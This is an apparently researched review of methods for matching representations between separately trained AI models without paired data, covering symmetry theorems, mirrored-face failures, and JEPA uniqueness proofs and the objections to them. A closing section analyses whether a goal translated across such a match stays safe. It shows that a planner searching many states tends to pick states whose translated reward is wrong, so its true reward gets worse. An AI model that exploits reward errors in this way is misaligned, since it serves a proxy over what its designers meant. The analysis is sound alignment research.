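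Adding more models can make the matching worse. Yin and colleagues expected the pooled CKA to rise steadily with the number of models, but it did not. When they enlarged the image pool to 11 models, including two versions of MAE, whose kernel differs from the others', the average FOSCTTM rose to about 0.20. Giving less weight to models that agree poorly with others of their own kind brought it back to about 0.01, and this weighting requires no image-caption pairs.

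The method also needs enough data. The pooled search failed on two collections of about 8,000 and 15,000 captioned pictures, with FOSCTTMs of 0.36 and 0.31, but succeeded when Yin and colleagues merged them with a third collection, for a total of about 42,000 pictures. On the small collections, they instead kept the map C from COCO and refit only each model's map into its pool, which lowered the FOSCTTM to about 0.015.

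### What the maps recover

Even the successful maps mostly recover coarse meaning. Yin and colleagues match images in iBOT-B to captions in MPNet. For a photograph of double-decker buses, GeoWarP's three nearest captions are all about zebras, so an agent using this map to look for zebras would have accepted the buses. ConsensusAlign's three are all about buses, but none is the photograph's own caption. For a photograph of a studio apartment with a twin bed, the nearest caption describes a living room next to a kitchen.

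The classification tests show the same limit. ConsensusAlign classified 85% of photographs correctly across ten everyday categories, but only 6.1% across 37 pet breeds (guessing would give 2.7%) and 2.2% across 100 aircraft types (guessing would give 1%). The map fitted on true pairs did little better, with 10.7% on pets and 2.4% on aircraft, so more pairs of the same sort would not supply the missing detail. This may be partly because COCO's captions describe ordinary scenes and seldom name a breed or an aircraft.

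Schnaus and colleagues showed how coarse the matching was by training an image generator on photographs alone, then giving it captions that GeoWarP had mapped into the image space. The pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked details from the caption. Using up to 100 true image-caption pairs made individual objects and attributes more accurate.

### When a wrong map scores higher

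GeoWarP's objective measures how close each image lands to its assigned text, regardless of whether their content matches. A run can therefore fail because the search misses a better-scoring map, as mini-vec2vec's did between GTR and GTE, or because a wrong map scores best. Yin and colleagues separated these causes by scoring ConsensusAlign's much better map for each pair of models on GeoWarP's objective.

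In 48 failed runs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM (lower is better) was between 0.05 and 0.3. In 44 of them, the better map also had a higher score than the one GeoWarP found, so the search had missed it. In another 17 runs, GeoWarP ended near chance, and the better map scored higher in only two. On average, the nearly random maps in these runs scored 0.520 and the good ones 0.486, although their FOSCTTMs were 0.405 and 0.017. More searching would not have helped in those cases because the worse map usually had the higher score.

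The problem was more severe for molecules and their written descriptions. A map fitted on true pairs had a FOSCTTM of 0.056 and a score of 0.271, while GeoWarP's maps had a FOSCTTM of 0.510, about chance, and a score of 0.522. Yin and colleagues then ran GeoWarP's rounds of matching and refitting starting from the map fitted on true pairs. After five rounds, the score had risen to 0.471 and the FOSCTTM had worsened to 0.188. The method moved away from the right answer because worse maps scored higher on its objective. Pooling did not fix this, and ConsensusAlign also ended at chance. Results were similar for radiology images and their captions.

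A wrong map can score higher than the correct one when the images and texts cover subjects in different proportions. Suppose each model places indoor scenes at +1 and outdoor scenes at −1, but 60% of the photographs are indoor and 60% of the texts are outdoor. Under the correct map, one-to-one matching has to pair 20% of the photographs with texts of the wrong kind, so the average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A map that swaps indoor with outdoor matches everything perfectly and scores 1. The same problem arises with the reversed frequencies on the three-state line. Yin and colleagues list similar coverage of subjects in the images and the texts among the conditions for a reliable match.

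### Detecting a wrong map without pairs

Someone without paired examples might run the search several times and keep the map with the highest score. Yin and colleagues tried this with four shorter GeoWarP runs for each pair of models, and 65 of 105 results still failed, compared with 68 for single runs.

A proposed check compares a map with maps fitted separately for other models. Suppose the map being checked joins image model 1 to text model 1. With seven image models and three text models, 12 other pairs include neither of these two, and the user fits a GeoWarP map for each. The user then takes 5,000 photographs and 5,000 unrelated texts, adds up the 12 maps' scores for every photograph-text combination, and finds the best one-to-one matches. The agreement score is the share of photographs that the map being checked matches to the same text as the combined maps do. Two unrelated sets of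 matches would agree on about one photograph in 5,000, a score of 0.0002.

This works because all the image models processed the same photographs and all the text models the same captions, so votes from different maps can be counted for the same items even though the coordinates differ. The method is slower than the matching itself because fitting the 21 reference maps that cover every pair took 136 minutes.

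On COCO, Yin and colleagues tested the agreement score on 161 separately fitted maps, of which 124 had failed. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful map, the score is higher for the successful map 97.4% of the time. GeoWarP's objective identifies the successful map 87.3% of the time. The agreement score also separated failed GeoWarP maps from successful ones in a test that matched English sentences with Chinese ones. All 15 failed maps scored at most 0.0028, and the ten successful maps scored at least 0.077.

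Ranking maps is easier than deciding whether a map is good enough. Yin and colleagues used the true pairs in COCO to choose a cutoff of 0.0207, which also separated good maps from bad ones in the English and Chinese test. But on the merged collection of 42,000 pictures, the same cutoff rejected 13 of 20 successful maps. A user without true pairs cannot set the cutoff for a new collection.

The score also becomes uninformative when all the reference maps fail. For molecules, the maps fitted without pairs scored at most 0.0016, which correctly indicates that nothing supports them. But the map fitted on true pairs scored at most 0.0008, even though it was good. Low agreement can therefore mean that either the map or the references are wrong.

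High agreement on a wrong map would be the more dangerous error, because the user would rely on the map. It would happen if the reference maps all made the same mistake. This is possible because they use the same photographs, texts and search method, and some of the models are closely related. In the tests so far, wrong maps have mostly been wrong in different ways, even for molecules and radiology, where the objective itself favours wrong answers. But if the photographs and texts favoured one particular swap, as in the indoor and outdoor example, every reference map could make that swap, and a wrong map with the same swap would get high agreement.

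## When the correspondence is unique

In some of the failed matches between images and text, a wrong map fitted better than a good one. Syrota and colleagues prove that, when two models describe the same data and agree on distances, the true correspondence is the only one that fits perfectly if and only if the data have no symmetry. The theorem assumes that every distance and frequency is known exactly, so it shows whether the information is enough to identify the correspondence, not whether a given program will find it.

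### What the theorem assumes

Photographs of a mug on a turntable each have thousands of pixels, but the turntable's angle determines every pixel, so the photographs trace a closed loop through the space of possible images. Syrota and colleagues assume that all data similarly lie on or near a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the raw observations. They also assume that the surface is finite and in one piece, and that data occur on every part of it.

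They also assume that each model gives every point on the surface its own representation, with neighbouring points going to neighbouring representations and back again. Two models are then like two atlases of one country that use different grids. To turn a grid reference in one atlas into a reference in the other, one finds the place and looks it up again:

A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a

Here f_a maps a representation in model a to the data point it stands for, and f_b⁻¹ maps that data point to its representation in model b. The correspondence A always exists under these assumptions, but computing it this way requires knowing which data point each representation stands for. Without pairs, only distances and frequencies are available.

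Distances are useful only if A preserves them, meaning that the two models assign the same distance to each pair of data points. Otherwise, a search for a distance-preserving map cannot find A.

These assumptions suit two models of the same kind of data much better than an image model and a text model, because a caption that fits many photographs doesn't give each one its own representation. Syrota and colleagues think the case of a single kind of data should be settled first.

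### Why symmetry decides the matter

The true correspondence A preserves distances and frequencies because both models take them from the same data. The proof works by finding which other maps also preserve them.

Every symmetry S of the data produces a rival to A, a wrong map that fits just as well. Here the rival is f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a, which maps a representation in model a to its data point, applies S, and maps the result to its representation in model b.

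Suppose T is a rival to A. T gives a round trip from a data point to its representation in model a, across to model b, and back to the data. This round trip also preserves distances and frequencies. If T differs from A, the round trip moves some data point, so it is a symmetry of the data. Every rival therefore comes from a symmetry, and if the data have none, A is the only candidate. The smallest example of a rival is the reversal of the three-state line in the first section.

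The condition mentions only the data. Larger models or longer training can't remove a symmetry that the data have.

### Data on a sphere

Syrota and colleagues illustrate the condition with data on the surface of an ordinary sphere. Model a keeps each point where it is, and model b turns the whole sphere by a fixed rotation R, so the correct correspondence is R.

If the data cover the sphere evenly, every rotation and reflection preserves the distances and frequencies. Combining R with any of them gives an equally good fit, so the problem has infinitely many answers.

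Suppose the data instead crowd around one point, the north pole, and thin out equally in all directions. A symmetry must now keep the pole in place, which rules out most rotations. But rotating the sphere about the axis through the pole still leaves the distribution unchanged, as does reflecting it in any plane that contains the axis, so infinitely many wrong correspondences remain.

A second, smaller cluster away from the poles rules out rotations about the polar axis, because they would move that cluster. The arrangement is still unchanged by one reflection, across the plane through the sphere's centre and both cluster centres. A third cluster off that plane rules out this reflection too, because that cluster's mirror image would fall where there is no cluster.

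A symmetry must send each cluster to a cluster of the same weight, so if the three weights differ, it leaves all three cluster centres where they are. Three directions that don't lie in one plane determine every other direction, so the symmetry then leaves every point on the sphere where it is. The same holds for clusters of equal weight if the three distances between their centres differ. But if all the centres lie in one plane through the middle of the sphere, the reflection in that plane is still a symmetry, whatever the weights.

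Syrota and colleagues tested this with 2,000 points for each model, drawn independently. Their simplest method describes each point by the share of the data within each distance of it, then pairs points whose descriptions match. With three clusters, it recovered R to within 5 degrees, even when the clusters were equal in weight and spread. When the data covered the sphere evenly or formed a single cluster, the error stayed large however many points the method used. On an evenly covered sphere, every point has the same description, and with a single cluster, all points at the same distance from its center do.

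When both models encoded the same 2,000 points in an unknown order, the method recovered R exactly, even for the uniformly covered sphere. A random sample is irregular even if its source is symmetric, and the distances between its points are almost certainly all different. Both models share this accidental pattern, so a program can use it to match the points. Tests that give both models the same items are therefore easier than matching two models from separate data, which have no such pattern in common. For separate samples, Syrota and colleagues prove only that the best match approaches the true one as the samples grow, and they don't say how fast.

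A unique answer can still be hard to find. For the three unequal clusters, at every sample size tested up to 256 points, a solver that compared all pairwise distances ended more than 90 degrees from R in four to eight of ten runs. The search gets stuck at matches that no small change improves. Syrota and colleagues therefore start from the simpler method, whose best answer a computer can reliably find, and gradually shift to comparing pairwise distances. With at least eight points, no run of this combined search ended more than 90 degrees from R.

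### How common symmetry is

Adding a little data at a point that an exact symmetry moves, and none at the place where it sends that point, is enough to break the symmetry. Syrota and colleagues prove that on any surface of the kind they assume, an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove every symmetry. They also prove that a small enough change can't create a symmetry where there was none. If a distribution has no symmetry, each possible rearrangement alters it by some definite amount, and a small enough change to the distribution can't make up for that.

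Mathematicians call a property of this kind generic. Syrota and colleagues expressly don't claim that the property holds for almost all distributions. The possible distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no standard measure for saying what share of them qualifies. In their result, a symmetry also counts as broken however slight the break, even if no realistic sample would reveal it.

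Common training methods push representations toward symmetry. Contrastive losses favor vectors spread evenly over a sphere, and the loss that Balestriero and LeCun use has the same symmetric, bell-shaped target as LeWorldModel's. If a network fully reached either target, its structure would not determine a unique match, as with the evenly covered sphere. Syrota and colleagues point out that when such losses give two models the same raw distances, they do so through this symmetry. The training that makes the two spaces comparable therefore also removes the information needed to match them.

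The two claims are compatible because they concern different distances. Suppose the data are dense in some regions of their surface and sparse in others. To spread its vectors evenly, a network has to stretch the dense regions and squeeze the sparse ones. Measuring distances along the data surface instead of between the vectors undoes the stretching and squeezing, so the unevenness returns.

Real networks also do not meet these targets. The text embeddings in the vec2vec experiments shared a large common component, which an evenly spread cloud would not have, and mini-vec2vec matched them almost perfectly using raw vectors.

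### Measuring distance through the decoder

Raw distances depend on choices that the data don't determine. Suppose three pictures lie in a row, each differing from the next by one unit of pixel change. Model a encodes them as 0, 1 and 2, while model b encodes them as 1, 2 and 4. Both can reconstruct the pictures perfectly. The two gaps are equal in model a, but the second is twice the first in model b, so no map that preserves raw distances can match the two encodings.

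Syrota and colleagues avoid this by using each model's decoder, the part that turns a representation back into data. They move from one representation to another in small steps, decode each step, and add up how much the output changes:

length = Σ ‖dec(z_t) − dec(z_{t−1})‖

The distance is the length of the shortest such path. In the example, both models now give two gaps of one unit. The experiments use straight paths because finding the shortest path for every pair would take too long. They also average over eight decoders per model. For two models of clothing pictures, the straight paths were typically 12–16% longer than the shortest ones, but the order of the distances was nearly the same.

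The tests used autoencoders whose training also pushes the vectors towards a chosen distribution, which was a plain bell curve for some models and a more flexible mixture for others. Under the true correspondence between two models of different kinds, distances measured through the decoder in one model correlated above 0.97 with those in the other. Raw distances correlated at only about 0.71 for handwritten digits and 0.61 for clothing.

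The researchers then matched such models with NGMA (Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment), which uses the combined search and fits a flexible map to its result. Each side had 3,000 images, and the two sides shared none. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images whose true counterpart ranked first.

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| NGMA, decoder distances | 0.955 | 0.871 |
| NGMA, raw distances | 0.026 | 0.051 |
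| GeoWarP | 0.571 | 0.065 |
| Best rotation from true pairs | 0.512 | 0.071 |

GeoWarP can beat the rotation fitted on true pairs because it first centres the vectors and scales them to length 1. The last row shows that no rotation would have solved the clothing task. When both models had the same kind of target distribution, the choice of distance mattered much less for digits, where NGMA scored 0.967 with decoder distances and 0.949 with raw ones.

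Models can be matched even if they were trained on different data. Syrota and colleagues trained pairs of gene-activity models on separate sets of lung cells, then matched each pair's representations without using paired cells. NGMA ranked the right cell first among 10,000 for up to 38% of cells, and the nearest cell was of the right type about nine times in ten. Even maps fitted on true cell pairs found only 36–69% of the cells, which means that much of the remaining error comes from the models themselves.

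Pixel distance is a choice too, but two image models share it because they reconstruct the same pixels. An image model's decoder produces pixels and a text model's produces words, so the decoders alone don't provide a common distance. The theorem would still apply if somebody supplied one. The method also takes a lot of computation. Computing the distances for 15,000 face pictures took about 810 hours on a graphics processor for each model.

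### The mirrored faces

The most instructive failures come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Syrota and colleagues trained several autoencoders on it and made 35 attempts to match two of them, using 7,500 pictures per model with none in common. They counted an attempt as successful if it ranked the true counterpart first for at least 30% of the 19,962 test faces. Seven attempts failed. In each of the 28 that succeeded, the true counterpart ranked first for at least 94% of faces.

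To find out what had happened in the other seven attempts, the researchers also encoded a left-to-right mirror image of every test picture. In these failed attempts, the map sent 91–99% of faces to the representation of their own mirror image and at most 11% to their true counterpart. In a second set of 35 attempts, which compared only pairwise distances, ten failed. In every failure across both sets, the map sent at least 87% of faces to their mirror images.

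Flipping every picture only rearranges the pixels, so the pixel distance between any two pictures stays the same, and a face and its mirror image are about equally common. The flip is therefore very nearly a symmetry of the data, ruled out only by any small difference in how often left-facing and right-facing pictures occur.

The maps consistently exchanged left and right for the whole collection of faces, and not because the models confused faces with their mirror images. Within a single model, a face's own mirror image was the nearest flipped face for only 10–12% of faces. Handwritten digits, which don't look alike when flipped, served as a control, and the maps sent fewer than 1% of them to their mirror images.

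When the program compared only pairwise distances, its own score did not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Failed attempts had a final mismatch of 0.0103–0.0108 and successful ones 0.0104–0.0106, so some failures scored better than any success. vec2vec's unstable runs tend to produce maps that match almost nothing, but a mirrored map pairs faces in an orderly way, so someone without true pairs would have little reason to distrust it.

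The theorem still holds here. If left-facing and right-facing pictures differ at all in frequency, and no other symmetry exists, perfect information would identify the correct map. But when the pictures are nearly symmetric, a sample may not contain enough information to do so. If the only difference were that 50.5% of faces looked left, a sample would need about 40,000 pictures, more than five times the number available here, for that excess to reach two standard errors.

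Describing each face by its distances to all the others, in addition to comparing pairs, fixed three of the ten failed attempts without making any successful one fail. GeoWarP also had trouble with the same collection, succeeding in 8 of 15 attempts on one group of models, where NGMA succeeded in 12.

### Joint-embedding networks and one rotation

Syrota and colleagues need distances to match across two models. The theorem of Balestriero and LeCun gives a reason they might match for the raw vectors of separately trained joint-embedding networks (JEPAs). Its precise form assumes that training makes the two vectors in each pair as similar as possible, while every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, a condition called whitening.

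The proof turns the image and text training problems into one problem about shared states. If that problem has only one best solution, both networks must learn it, though one network's version may be rotated or reflected relative to the other's.

A small case shows what makes the solution unique. Suppose there are four equally common states and the network gives each one a single number. In 60% of pairs, both members come from the same state. In 30%, they link states 1 and 2 or states 3 and 4. In the remaining 10%, they link states 1 and 3 or states 2 and 4. The cost of an assignment is the average squared difference within pairs:

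| Numbers for states 1 to 4 | Pairs that differ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | 30% | 1.2 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 40% | 1.6 |

Every other permitted assignment is a blend of these three, and its cost is the weighted average of theirs. The top row therefore has the lowest cost, as does the same row with all signs reversed. An image network and a text network would both put states 1 and 2 together. Balestriero and LeCun require this gap between the lowest cost and the next one. If the two kinds of link were equally common, at 20% each, the first two rows would tie at 0.8 and any blend of them would be just as good.

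The theorem doesn't determine which rotation connects the two networks. In the example, one network might learn −1, −1, 1, 1 and the other 1, 1, −1, −1. In both, half of the states are at −1 and half at 1, so the reversal can't be detected from unpaired data. Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that the averages and correlations of unpaired vectors carry no information about the rotation.

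In a k-dimensional space, k paired examples determine the rotation exactly if their vectors are linearly independent. With only k − 1 such pairs, one reflection remains undetermined. If the pairs are noisy, it is enough to have a number of them proportional to k times the noise variance, divided by the square of the acceptable error.

Structure finer than averages and correlations may determine the rotation without pairs. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with GeoWarP by matching DINOv2 with text networks trained on descriptions of web images. On COCO, their largest joint-embedding text network had an average FOSCTTM of 0.018, compared with 0.287 for a network trained to predict the next word of the same texts. On a smaller collection of captioned photographs, the joint-embedding network ranked the right caption first for 16% of 1,000 test images on average, though results varied widely between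 runs. The other text models they tried reached at most 0.3%.

So these vectors stay irregular enough to match, even though their training pushes them towards a symmetric cloud. The COCO result is weaker evidence about the choice of training pairs. A network trained on pairs of corrupted copies of the same text, which the theory predicts should do worse, scored 0.026.

### Objections to the joint-embedding proof

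The guarantee is vacuous when both members of every training pair come from the same state, because all three rows of the table above then have zero loss. Xin Li objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) that Balestriero and LeCun describe exactly this case when they introduce their recommended pairs as two observations of one scene.

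With 60 states and vectors of eight numbers, the solution is far from unique. The equally good solutions form a family with 436 free dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions. Two of these solutions can be completely uncorrelated, so no rotation brings them any closer together.

Xin Li doesn't dispute the algebra, but does dispute whether the theorem explains the experiments. The formal theorem allows pairs that link different but related states, as in the table, and it can hold for such pairs. In the experiments, the text networks mostly trained on several descriptions of one image. Real descriptions are vague, and a sentence about a dog on a beach fits many scenes. This vagueness might link related scenes and restore a definite answer, but the theorem also assumes that a description determines its scene, and a vague description doesn't. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge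 that none of their experiments meets the conditions exactly. As of early December 2026, they don't seem to have published a reply to Li's objection.

The experiments remain evidence that the choice of training pairs affects how similar two models become, as Xin Li accepts. One of the theoretical results also holds. It sets a minimum on the mismatch between two networks when one encodes details missing from the other's input, such as the wording of a caption. That minimum is zero when neither network encodes such details, but the networks can still be uncorrelated in that case.

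Another objection is that the proof of uniqueness covers whitening, but the networks in the experiments were trained with a penalty for departing from a bell-shaped distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assumed uniqueness under that penalty without proving it. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs cases where uniqueness fails.

In the simplest case there are two scenes, each of which the network can observe in two ways. Three quarters of the training pairs show the same scene twice and the rest link the two scenes, with the way of observing chosen afresh each time. A network that encodes only the scene has two output values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Suppose a network instead gives the observations of one scene 0.1 and 1.3 and those of the other −0.1 and −1.3. Differences between paired observations then contribute 0.30 to the loss, but the four values fit the bell curve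 so much better that the total loss is under 0.37, compared with more than 0.41 for every network that encodes only the scene.

Xu proves that every best solution in this case gives different values to the two observations of at least one scene. Swapping those two values leaves the loss unchanged, since nothing in training favours one way of observing over the other. The swap therefore produces another best solution that is neither a copy of the first nor its sign reversal. In the example above, whose four values are not necessarily the best ones, swapping 0.1 and 1.3 keeps the loss the same but gives an assignment whose correlation with the original is only 0.58.

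Xu also gives a 512-dimensional case that combines the penalty with exact whitening. There, too, every best solution encodes details that paired observations don't share. The proof guarantees only that these details take up more than 0.015% of the representation. This refutes the assumption of exact agreement but doesn't show that real networks end up far apart.

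## Whether a matched structure can carry a goal safely

Even if a search finds the one correct correspondence between two models, a designer who wants to move a goal across it still needs the translated goal to reward what the designer meant in every state an agent might choose to reach. Nobody appears to have published a complete argument that structure-only matching can achieve this. Several researchers have published parts of one, mostly for other purposes, and the version below combines them.

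### The hopeful argument

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in sequence. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

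The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. If someone tells a competent maintenance robot either to repair a machine or to fetch an engineer, it will pick the option more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the odds. By posing many either-or goals of this kind, a tester can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

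√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error is at most 0.075 for goals 100 steps deep, a failure rate of 10% and a transition that happens half the time. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent able to adapt to many kinds of change in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain a model.

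The next part of the argument is that the world favours certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis and divides it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it. To predict what a gearbox will do, for example, one needs each gear's angle of rotation and can ignore the motions of its atoms. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and the third is that many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth presented the hypothesis in 2021 as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test.

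Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the convergence claim. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that an agent who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by observing the other. They call this condition mediation. They then ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses.

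Her latent must also be redundant, meaning that she could work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one half is almost no help in predicting the state of the other.

Bob's latent must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a guarantee that covers those choices requires each part alone to determine Alice's latent.

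The strongest version of the combined argument starts from the premise that capable agents in the same world need accurate models of it. Natural concepts are the most efficient way to build such models, so capable agents will tend to share them. A goal stated in those concepts will then have a counterpart inside every capable agent, and the structure around that counterpart may be enough to find it. Transition probabilities would help, since they add information that distances lack. On the three-state line, suppose a step to the right succeeds 90% of the time and a step to the left 70%. Reversing the line would swap the two figures, so a matching program that compared them would reject the reversal.

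Wentworth had applied a similar idea to human values a year earlier, in *Alignment By Default*. He gave about a 70% chance that many systems trained only to predict would end up with a simple internal encoding of human values. He also wrote that a way to translate such an encoding into successor systems would help align them. But he gave the whole path only about a 10% chance of working in the short term. Wentworth has since narrowed the claim. He thinks the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether human values are.

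Neither theorem is strong enough to support the combined argument. Richens and colleagues take the list of states as given and recover the probabilities of moving between them. Their result doesn't constrain how the agent's internal vectors are arranged, and a program that matches shapes relies on that arrangement.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make the same predictions about the same observables. If two models can process the same observation, a designer can run both on it and record a pair, so Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies most naturally where paired data are available. The guarantee also establishes that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. They write that agents would still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. If two models share a natural latent with the values hot and cold, a program given only the latent's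 shape could still match one model's hot with the other's cold. In *The Plan*, his 2025 status report, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold on the problem but adds that his main focus has moved elsewhere.

### What a goal refers to

Wentworth also wrote the best-known statement of the difficulty. According to *The Pointers Problem*, people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, and they infer most of these variables without ever observing them directly. For example, someone may want people they will never meet to be happy. They care about those people's actual happiness, so neither their own estimate of it nor a reassuring photograph would satisfy the wish. To help, an AI system must therefore find what corresponds to the variable "their happiness" in its own model or in the world.

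A person may value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, a more accurate model will contain no counterpart to them. Trees are easier to match. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others, so the concept refers to something definite. Wentworth asks which variables in a person's model have a counterpart, and what it is. An AI system that adopted the person's own model could plan using false beliefs, while one that used a better model might have nothing in that model that matches the goal.

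The usual methods of structure-only matching can't return "no match". A program that looks for a one-to-one pairing gives every state a partner, so it would match the ghosts to whatever best fitted the surrounding distances, and the goal would then reward that. Wentworth expects that a good general method would report an error in such cases instead of returning a wrong match, and that errors would be rare if natural abstractions work as he thinks. Other alignment researchers doubt that a general method can settle these cases at all. They think what should happen to a goal whose object turns out not to exist depends on what the person who holds the goal would endorse.

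### The closest experiments

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have used structure-only matching to carry a reward function, or any other explicit goal, from one language model to another. The nearest work comes from simulated control tasks. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) conveyed the goal to an agent through one recording of an expert performing a task in a different body or environment, without any paired states.

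Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL), compares the distances between moments in the expert's run with the distances between moments in the agent's own run. It then looks for the pairing of moments with the smallest mismatch, as in minimising L(π), except that each moment may split its weight among several partners. If θ_ij is the weight that joins the expert's moment i to the agent's moment j, the agent's reward at moment j is

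r_j = − Σ (d_E(i, i′) − d_A(j, j′))² θ_ij θ_i′j′

where d_E and d_A are the distances in the two environments and the sum runs over i, i′ and j′. The agent therefore earns more for behaviour whose shape resembles the expert's. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this avoids any direct comparison between an expert state and an agent state, which may have no meaning when the two have different sensors or bodies. It also lists an alternative for cases where some matching states are known.

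Fickinger and colleagues prove that GWIL works when the two environments have the same distances, rewards, transitions and starting points once their states and actions are matched correctly. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a policy with the same shape as an optimal one. On the three-state line, an expert that starts in the middle and goes to the right end has the same shape as an imitator that goes to the left end, and GWIL rewards both equally. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that, in practice, running the method from several random starts can find an optimal policy. But choosing among those runs requires some way to recognise the intended behaviour, which the distances don't provide.

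Within that limit, the results are encouraging. GWIL learned optimal behaviour from a single demonstration in several simulated tasks, including some in which the two bodies differed in more than orientation. But these experiments used the states of simulated bodies and distances that the researchers chose. They did not require finding a goal inside a network's learned representations.

Experiments on language models have moved content that resembles a goal, but always by using matched pairs. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses news text to fit a rotation between models that had each learned a different language. The same rotation then carried factual concepts, such as which city is a country's capital, from an English model to French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese ones. Inserting a concept's vector without rotating it sometimes had the opposite effect. The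 researchers suggest that the receiving model treats the unrotated vector as "a coherent signal pointing in the wrong direction". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* extends such transfers to image classifiers, again using concepts known to match.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Researchers usually judge a correspondence by an average, such as the mean cosine between translated vectors and the true ones. But an agent pursuing a goal searches for the states that score highest, not average ones, and a state can score highly because of errors in the translated goal.

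One of the vec2vec translations had an average cosine of 0.87. To see what a cosine like that could mean for a goal, take a simple reward, g · y, where g is a direction of length 1 that represents the goal and y is the true vector for a state, also of length 1. If ŷ is the translated vector, the distance between the two is

‖ŷ − y‖ = √(2 − 2 × 0.87) ≈ 0.51

The error in the reward is g · (ŷ − y), which can't exceed the length of ŷ − y, so a reward can be wrong by up to 0.51. The error is largest when ŷ − y points in the direction of g, in which case the true reward is −0.255 and the translated reward is +0.255.

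In a space with many dimensions, an error that points in a random direction is almost at right angles to g. With 768 dimensions, the typical error in the reward would be 0.51/√768, or about 0.02, which is small but not negligible. If the states pointed in random directions, their true rewards would typically be only about 1/√768, or 0.036, from zero, so the typical error would be about half as large as the differences the goal is supposed to detect.

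When a planner considers many states and chooses the one with the highest translated reward, and the errors are purely random, the true reward of the chosen state is on average 87% of its translated reward. The planner consistently overestimates its choice because it is more likely to pick states whose errors raise their translated reward. Searching more still helps, since the true reward rises along with the translated one.

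Suppose instead that one state in 10,000 has the worst-case error. Its translated reward is 0.255, while the best of 100,000 ordinary states would score only about 0.16, so a planner will choose one of these bad states whenever it finds one. The table gives the average true reward of the planner's choice.

| States searched | With random errors only | Chance of meeting a bad state | With bad states included |
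|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 63% | −0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | Over 99.9% | −0.25 |

More search improves the outcome up to a point, then ruins it. Every state in this example, including the bad ones, has a cosine of exactly 0.87 with its true counterpart, so the mean and lowest cosines would be the same with or without the bad states.

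However, real errors may be closer to the random case, and a designer can limit how many states a planner searches. In the example, a planner that considers 100 states loses almost nothing to the bad ones. Some tasks also tolerate errors, since the stitched driving agents performed nearly as well as intact ones.

But the errors are unlikely to be random. A map fitted on ordinary text or frames is least reliable on unusual inputs, as vec2vec's results on medical records showed, and a search for extreme rewards tends to lead to unusual states. In lunar landing, control was very poor even though the average cosine was above 0.9. A designer can limit the search, but that gives up some of the benefit of a capable planner.

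The theorem about natural latents is robust to small errors, but these errors are averages too. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's result is only 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which the second batch barely helps predict the first result, and an agent that could choose its coin might choose one of those.

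### Distinctions that models do not share

A goal may depend on a distinction that one model represents and the other doesn't. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, so two good models with different purposes can leave out different things. The image and text models in the earlier retests agreed on broad categories but organised the details differently.

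The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a gap in the same place. For an event with a one-in-a-thousand probability, and the same depth and failure rate as before, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and behave as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited skill or short horizons need not learn rare transitions. Rare events matter to many safety goals, since a designer may care most about an accident that almost never occurs.

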